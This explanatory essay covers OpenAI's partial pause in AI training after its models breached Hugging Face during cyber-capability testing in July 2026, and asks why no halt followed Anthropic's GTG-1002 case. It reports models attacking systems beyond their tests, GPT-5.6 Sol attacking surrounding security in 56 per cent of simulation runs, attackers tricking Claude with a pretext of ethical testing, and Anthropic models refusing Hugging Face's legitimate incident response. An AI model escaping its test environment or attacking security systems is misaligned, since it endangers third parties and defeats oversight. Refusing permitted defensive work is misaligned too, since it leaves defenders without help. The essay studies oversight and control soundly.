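In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release.

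OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. This was the most complete halt of any model that summer, but no customers were waiting for the prototype, and OpenAI kept developing other models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two wider measures. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on what it does, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's August statement mentions no stop to pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns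 from large amounts of text.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, let other work continue, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

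By 18 August the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and "a significant number" of other Astra workloads. Smaller training runs and tests continued. On 28 August it restarted the largest run, after a hold of at least ten days (counting from the announcement) and at most about six weeks (counting from the incident). On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged it fit for release with limits on its advanced cyber functions. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

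OpenAI did not present any of this as a general halt. Its policy newsletter, *When progress requires pacing*, said that the company had not paused all research, training or products, and that "the point is not to stop progress".

### What the incident caused and what the test caused

OpenAI's explanations varied slightly over time. On 18 August, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quoted the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, a spokesperson told reporters that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). By OpenAI's written account of 1 September, "everything" is an exaggeration, but that account also ties the two-week pause to the incident.

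The timing supports that link. OpenAI didn't say in its August and September statements when the two weeks began. If they began by 21 July, they ended by 4 August, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra.

| Measure | Main cause, judging by OpenAI's statements |
|---|---|
| Deactivating the research prototype | The incident |
| Stopping risky model runs in research clusters | The incident |
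| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The incident |
| Pausing Astra work that failed the new security controls | Astra's test results |
| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools | Astra's test results |
| Holding the largest run until 28 August | Both, plus a demand for better evidence of alignment |
| Restricting Astra's advanced cyber functions | Astra's Critical rating |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A misaligned model doesn't behave as its developer intends. Misalignment was a separate reason for caution, because a model can be misaligned without being an expert hacker, and the Critical cyber threshold doesn't mention alignment.

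A real intrusion caused the broadest pause, which no cyber threshold required. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated only High, a level that doesn't require a halt, and OpenAI's policy has no rule for stopping training after an incident. The policy did cover Astra's test results, but they led at first to a narrower measure, limited to work without adequate security.

### The evidence for rating Astra Critical

OpenAI began with ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100 per cent, but it might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text. It also used two zero-days that were not part of the test. OpenAI was reporting them to the software's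 maintainers.

The evidence closest to the threshold came from assessments led by human experts, in which Astra went well beyond anything known from 2025. It found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an exploit that let a web page run commands on the user's computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

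OpenAI's published evidence still doesn't fully match the threshold. It covers one browser and one operating system, while the threshold requires "many" hardened critical systems, although a flaw in a popular browser could expose a great many computers. The threshold also requires that the model work "without human intervention". In its summary of the finding, OpenAI claims that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which is weaker because a person could still step in occasionally. The company gave no evidence on the threshold's other branch, which concerns novel attacks from start to finish. However, its policy allows a rating to rest on "holistic judgment", and it is safer for a developer to rate its own model too high than too low.

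The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the Critical cyber threshold "extremely high". Less than 17 months after publishing the threshold's wording, OpenAI decided that a model had met it.

### Releasing a Critical model

A model rated Critical can still be released, but OpenAI had to show that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm from malicious users and from the model acting on its own.

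To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In tests using requests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). OpenAI also has separate programs that look for misuse, and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, so getting past the model's refusal is not enough by itself.

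OpenAI tested how Astra behaves on its own in a simulation based on the July incident. The simulation gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra may only have learned to avoid the kind of mistake OpenAI was now looking for.

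The public would get Astra with these protections. Its most advanced cyber functions would go first to a small group of testers and then, through the Daybreak Blue programme, to more defenders. According to Forlini, the first group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI declined to name.

OpenAI acknowledged that such restrictions would also prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Hugging Face ran into this problem in July, when Anthropic's models refused to help it respond to the attack and it had to use an open-source Chinese model instead. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to widen access, because it regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

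### Whether OpenAI followed its own instruction

The instruction to halt applies until a Critical standard exists. When OpenAI wrote it in April 2025, the policy's appendix described safeguards only for High models. Astra arrived before the update that was supposed to add the missing standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the policy on 18 August. On 1 September, OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 wording.

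One view is that the instruction took effect on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out a Critical rating. The company had likewise treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February because it couldn't rule that level out. But it did not halt Astra's development in August. Work that met the new security controls continued, including some training. On this view, that was consistent with the policy only if the new controls already amounted to a Critical standard.

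OpenAI could argue that they did. It had spent the weeks since the incident defining stricter rules for isolating its models from the internet and other systems, and the policy requires it only to specify a standard, not to meet it everywhere. But its 7 August announcement didn't describe the controls as a complete Critical standard. OpenAI later said it held back its larger runs while it "established higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environments, so its standards for those runs were still incomplete after some other Astra training had resumed.

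On the other view, the instruction took effect only when OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical. By then the company considered its safeguards adequate and had restarted the largest run four days earlier, so there was nothing left to halt. This reading fits the words "reaches a Critical capability threshold" in the policy, but it would let a developer avoid ever halting by postponing the rating until its standards were ready.

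The first view seems better, because a rule meant to prevent dangerous development should apply even if the developer hasn't finished its paperwork. Under that view, OpenAI followed the purpose of the instruction more closely than its wording. It held back the training most likely to make its models more capable, set new requirements, and resumed after putting them in place. The wording calls for stopping all development of a model that might be Critical until a standard exists, and OpenAI did not do that.

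Outsiders had too little information at the time to settle the matter. OpenAI had described its new controls in general terms but had not published a Critical standard to check them against. It published safeguards for research, internal use and public release on 18 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. This was almost 12 weeks after the largest run restarted. The safeguards include training without an internet connection and a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

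OpenAI had been more precise about stopping individual runs. It aims for its monitoring system to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Unlike the instruction to halt at Critical, this rule sets a deadline, assigns the decision to specific teams and makes pausing the default when they are unsure. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

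### Who decided, and how others judged the pause

Under the 2025 policy, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it, though the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the board's safety committee on the controls it introduced after the incident, but did not say in its statements who decided to restart the largest run.

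No outside body had to approve the restart. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research agreed to assess how the models had behaved in the July incident, a different task from judging whether training could safely resume. OpenAI also promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

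It is also unclear who could have penalised OpenAI for breaking its own rule. A watchdog group raised a similar issue in February, alleging that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke both the company's safety commitments and California's new AI law. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Violating the law could cost the company millions of dollars.

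Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. She thought a developer should take as long as it needs to meet reasonable safety standards, so the length of a delay matters less than what the developer achieves during it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but he expected the length and rigour of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

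Other commentators stressed how much work had continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies", and Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". Forlini doubted that anyone could judge the new safeguards until OpenAI published a full technical account of the incident.

By August the companies preferred the word "pacing". thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who says that pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means declining to accelerate enormously. OpenAI did some of both. It stopped particular runs but never tried to keep its best models at their existing level of ability.

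Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, saw a commercial motive for pausing, since a company can't last if its products are unreliable. If he is right, developers have a good reason to pause when their own models misbehave during tests. They have a weaker reason when a customer uses a reliable model to attack others, as GTG-1002 did with Claude, because the product still works well for that customer.

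Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic said that August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had just published. OpenAI began asking for common rules, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development between laboratories and countries. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a later proposal under which developers would have to show at each agreed threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI argued that its pause had hurt it competitively and that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. The proposal did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

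## Why no halt followed the episodes of 2024–2025

OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, although no threshold required it to. No similar pause followed the episodes of 2024–2025. None of those episodes clearly met a condition that required a halt, but this only partly explains the difference, because developers can pause without being required to, and governments can ask them to pause.

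### What officials did after November 2025

Within two weeks of Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify. The committee's leaders called the incident "consequential" because it showed what state-backed attackers could do with commercial American AI, even when the provider had strong safeguards. They added that the same abilities were critical for defence, and that Congress needed to understand this "dual-use balance".

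US senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) sent six questions to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They asked when Anthropic had alerted the government, whether the attackers had targeted US agencies, and how his office would work with AI companies to limit such attacks. They did not ask whether Anthropic should stop training more capable models.

*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) records the hearing of 17 December 2025. Testifying for Anthropic, Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, asked for rapid government testing of models, better sharing of threat information, more AI tools for defenders, and continued limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, said in his opening statement that it was "not about slowing innovation".

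Representative Seth Magaziner came closest to proposing a binding rule. He asked what regulation would ensure that commercial AI products had adequate guardrails, and suggested that the country needed baseline standards. Royal Hansen of Google replied by describing a security framework Google had published and an industry coalition it had helped found, neither of which is a regulation.

Official concern grew after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. In May, 32 House members wrote to Cairncross about the large number of software flaws AI systems were finding. They asked for a plan to handle reports of these flaws and for wider access to the systems for trusted defenders (Office of Representative Latta, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was considering action of its own, but that officials disagreed about how aggressive new rules should be.

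President Trump signed an executive order at the start of June. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), the order asks developers to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release, but developers may refuse. Some technology companies had reportedly lobbied against an earlier version with a longer testing period.

Later that month, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that advanced AI will transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The agencies' leaders urged organisations to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, restrict access, rehearse their response to a breach and use AI for defence, but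 acknowledged that none of these steps was new.

The agencies did not call on AI developers to stop or slow down. That is weak evidence of what their leaders thought about a halt, since the agencies advise on security and don't regulate AI training. Congress can require a halt, but no member proposed one at the December hearing. Sanders and Casar's bill, which includes a pause, came ten months after Anthropic's report.

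### Rules that did not require a halt

Nobody had the job of ordering a halt. The scientists who wrote the Beijing red lines could not declare a breach with any legal effect, and no other body had taken on the task. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, which announced the results of their September 2024 meeting in Venice, proposed filling this gap with national AI safety authorities that would register models, collect incident reports, and agree on tripwires and contingency plans with their counterparts abroad. With such authorities in place, Anthropic could have reported GTG-1002 to a body whose job included judging whether a system had crossed a line.

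US policy was moving away from a halt. At the December hearing, Representative LaMonica McIver said that Trump had recently signed an order that would overturn state AI regulations deemed burdensome.

No company was forced to stop because no authority could order one to, but that doesn't explain why no company chose to stop. OpenAI's pause in 2026 was voluntary.

Companies also tied their halt rules to abilities measured in tests, mostly before release. This made sense because a test can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone uses it. But the rules included no formal way for a report of real misuse, however serious, to trigger a halt. Anthropic wrote that it had used the GTG-1002 attack pattern to inform its detection systems and its "cyber harm policy frameworks", but did not mention reviewing its training plans.

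A formal route would probably have changed little by itself, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold against which to judge a retest of Claude.

In October 2026, 420 scientists proposed in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* that an international body record cases in which AI models escape from the environments meant to contain them. Developers would have to report such cases, and would at first keep models with strong cyber abilities disconnected from the internet by default. The proposal fits the Hugging Face intrusion better than it fits GTG-1002, whose operators used Claude as ordinary customers. It doesn't give the new body power to stop training.

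Company policies prescribed safeguards for abilities below the top level. Anthropic had no cyber levels, but it responded to GTG-1002 much as those policies would have required. It banned the accounts, improved its classifiers (programs that flag harmful requests) and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early.

The weakness of this approach is that the usual response to failed safeguards is more safeguards. Anthropic had already banned accounts and improved its detection after GTG-2002, which it reported in August 2025. GTG-1002 then attacked for up to two weeks before Anthropic noticed in mid-September. Graham told Magaziner that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, split the work into pieces that looked harmless, and persuaded Claude that it was doing ethical security testing.

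A stricter policy could treat repeated failures as evidence that the safeguards don't work and require a pause until the developer can show that they do. Anthropic's policy had no such rule for cyber attacks.

### The argument from defence

In its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic says it continues to develop and release models that people can misuse in this way because the abilities that helped the attackers also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It considers sophisticated attacks inevitable and wants Claude, with its safeguards, to help security staff detect and disrupt them. The company says its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the campaign.

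Big Sleep and the systems in DARPA's contest found flaws that developers could repair. Hansen told the House hearing that the world has far more defenders than attackers, but they need to start using AI. He also described CodeMender, a Google agent that finds and repairs flaws.

The main objection is that defenders are slow to act on what they learn. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who also testified, cited a Verizon report which found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws in network edge devices, such as VPN endpoints, and that the median fix took 32 days. The median time for attackers to begin mass exploitation of flaws on a US government list is five days. The two medians cover different sets of flaws, but together they suggest that many organisations stay exposed for weeks after attackers are ready.

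BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report by Bengio and colleagues, gives a reason for the gap. An organisation has to fit defensive AI into complex systems and procedures, while a small group can use an offensive tool with very little infrastructure. CodeMender may speed up patch writing, but a hospital still has to install the patch. In the meantime, the patch can even help attackers. In November 2026, exploit_agent worked out flaws from the patches that fixed them.

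Anthropic's answer also doesn't fully justify training stronger models. During a halt, defenders could keep using the existing Claude, as Anthropic's investigators did. A company can also give a new model to selected defenders without releasing it to the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Training a stronger model is necessary for defence only if attackers would otherwise get a comparable one from a competing developer.

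Developers continued to stress defence in 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports on an open letter, with more than 100 signatories, about the threat AI-enabled attacks pose to hospitals, technology firms and other companies.

### Doubts about the evidence

Doubt about Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 does not seem to explain why no halt followed, because the officials who responded publicly mostly accepted the account, and some went further than Anthropic had. Many outside experts did doubt it, and only Anthropic had the full logs, so governments might reasonably have refused to halt an industry on one company's word.

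Hassan and Ernst wrote that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation "without any human involvement", although Anthropic had said that people supervised that work and approved its main steps. Representative Josh Brecheen told the hearing that such campaigns now needed "little to no human interaction". Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against our country", while Graham, in his written statement, described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. These legislators believed the episode was more alarming than Anthropic had reported and still didn't propose a halt, so doubt about the evidence can't have held them back.

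Anthropic trusted its own investigation, so doubt doesn't explain its decision either. Doubt would have mattered more if a government had ordered a halt and the company had challenged the order. In July 2026, the Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* warned that there was still no shared, evidence-based understanding of how people actually misuse AI.

In his testimony, Graham gave one number that is missing from Anthropic's report, a "preliminary estimate" that "one human operator" had managed Claude's work. The report refers to several operators, so he may have meant one at a time. If his estimate is right, there is a stronger case that the campaign met Google DeepMind's February 2025 uplift level.

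### Competition and Anthropic's change of policy

At the hearing, Representative Morgan Luttrell said he didn't think the United States could stop, because "if we slow down, everyone else is going to keep going". Ogles said America's adversaries would not use guardrails. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, also had little opportunity to agree on a joint halt. According to Chatham House, their governments paused their dialogue on AI safety in 2024 and did not agree to reopen it until May 2026.

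Graham argued that the American lead had helped to expose GTG-1002, because the attackers used Claude on account of the best models being American, and this allowed Anthropic to detect them and warn the government. If Chinese models caught up, he said, attackers could use those instead, and "we simply won't see the attacks coming". This is a good reason to want a lead. Although Graham did not draw this conclusion, a lead also makes a pause easier, since a developer that is well ahead can stop for a while without losing its position.

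In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces the promise to the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023. In the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic said it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

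Anthropic (2026) announced the new version of the policy on 24 February, describing it as a "voluntary framework". The policy contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

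*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes Anthropic's fuller reasoning. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is plausible for a long pause, during which customers and researchers might move to less careful companies. But it applies whenever a less careful rival exists, so a company that fully accepted this reasoning would never pause alone. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023.

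thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from any AI laboratory were worthless. The policy also proved easy to change, since Anthropic lists three further versions between the February announcement and the end of May.

The change doesn't directly explain why Anthropic did not halt in 2025. The pause rule was still in force when GTG-1002 attacked, but a cyber ability could not trigger it. The company's reasoning is better evidence of how it would have answered a request to halt that November.

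US senators worried that even a short government intervention could help China. In August 2026 they wrote to the administration about the 18 days of export controls on Anthropic's newest models. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), they supported protecting national security while keeping America's "competitive lead". According to CyberScoop, the senators noted that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist nearly doubled during the controls. This is weak evidence of harm, because share prices rise for many reasons and 18 days is a short time, but it shows how harmful some legislators would consider a real halt.

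### What the scientists asked for in 2026

The scientists behind the Beijing red lines did not call for a halt in response to the new attacks. They met again in London on 17–19 April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and issued a statement about cyber and biological attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text.

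To counter cyber attacks, the scientists wanted governments to protect critical infrastructure, build their own capacity to test models, share information about threats and invest in more resilient software. They wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models and check the identity of other users. The scientists called these measures "necessary but not sufficient".

Their strongest request was for thresholds of cyber ability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", which would address the lack of binding rules. A delay would give developers and defenders time to assess the risks and repair flaws. It would matter most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall them. But the proposal wouldn't stop the developer from training a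 stronger model during the delay.

This demand is milder than the one made in Beijing, where the scientists wanted governments to prevent the development of systems that breach the red lines. One likely reason is that AI systems already had the dangerous abilities. The London statement says that AI systems can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that some damage is now likely. It doesn't say whether any system has crossed the Beijing cyber line, so even the scientists who drew that line had not declared a breach.

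### Which explanations would have been enough

OpenAI's pause of July 2026 is a useful test, because most of the obstacles of 2025 were still there.

| Explanation | Still true in July 2026? | Enough alone to rule out a required halt in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could order a halt | Yes | Yes, unless a company's own rule required one |
| Misuse had no formal route to a halt | Yes | No: a later test could still have triggered one |
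| Policies prescribed safeguards below the top level | Yes | Yes, since no episode clearly reached that level |
| The same abilities serve defence | Yes | No: a rule could require a halt anyway |
| The evidence was disputed | No: OpenAI and Hugging Face both reported the intrusion | No: Anthropic and leading legislators accepted it |
| Stopping alone was costly | Yes | No: a rule could require a halt anyway |

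Even if a law had bound Anthropic to a policy like OpenAI's, GTG-1002 would probably have led only to better safeguards. If Anthropic's voluntary policy had instead required a halt after such an attack, the company could still have rewritten the policy, as it did in February 2026, and no authority could have stopped the change.

OpenAI paused despite all the obstacles that remained in 2026, so none of them makes a voluntary pause impossible. But its pause was short and partial, and it doesn't show that a company would be willing to stop all training for months. Competition remains the best explanation for why no company has tried that.

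The most important difference between 2025 and 2026 may be who caused the intrusions. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company during OpenAI's own tests, so pausing some of that work directly reduced the danger. In 2025, the attackers were Anthropic's customers, and banning them immediately cut off their access to Claude. Pausing the training of the next model would not have removed GTG-1002 from any network, and would have made sense only as a precaution against what attackers might do with a stronger Claude.
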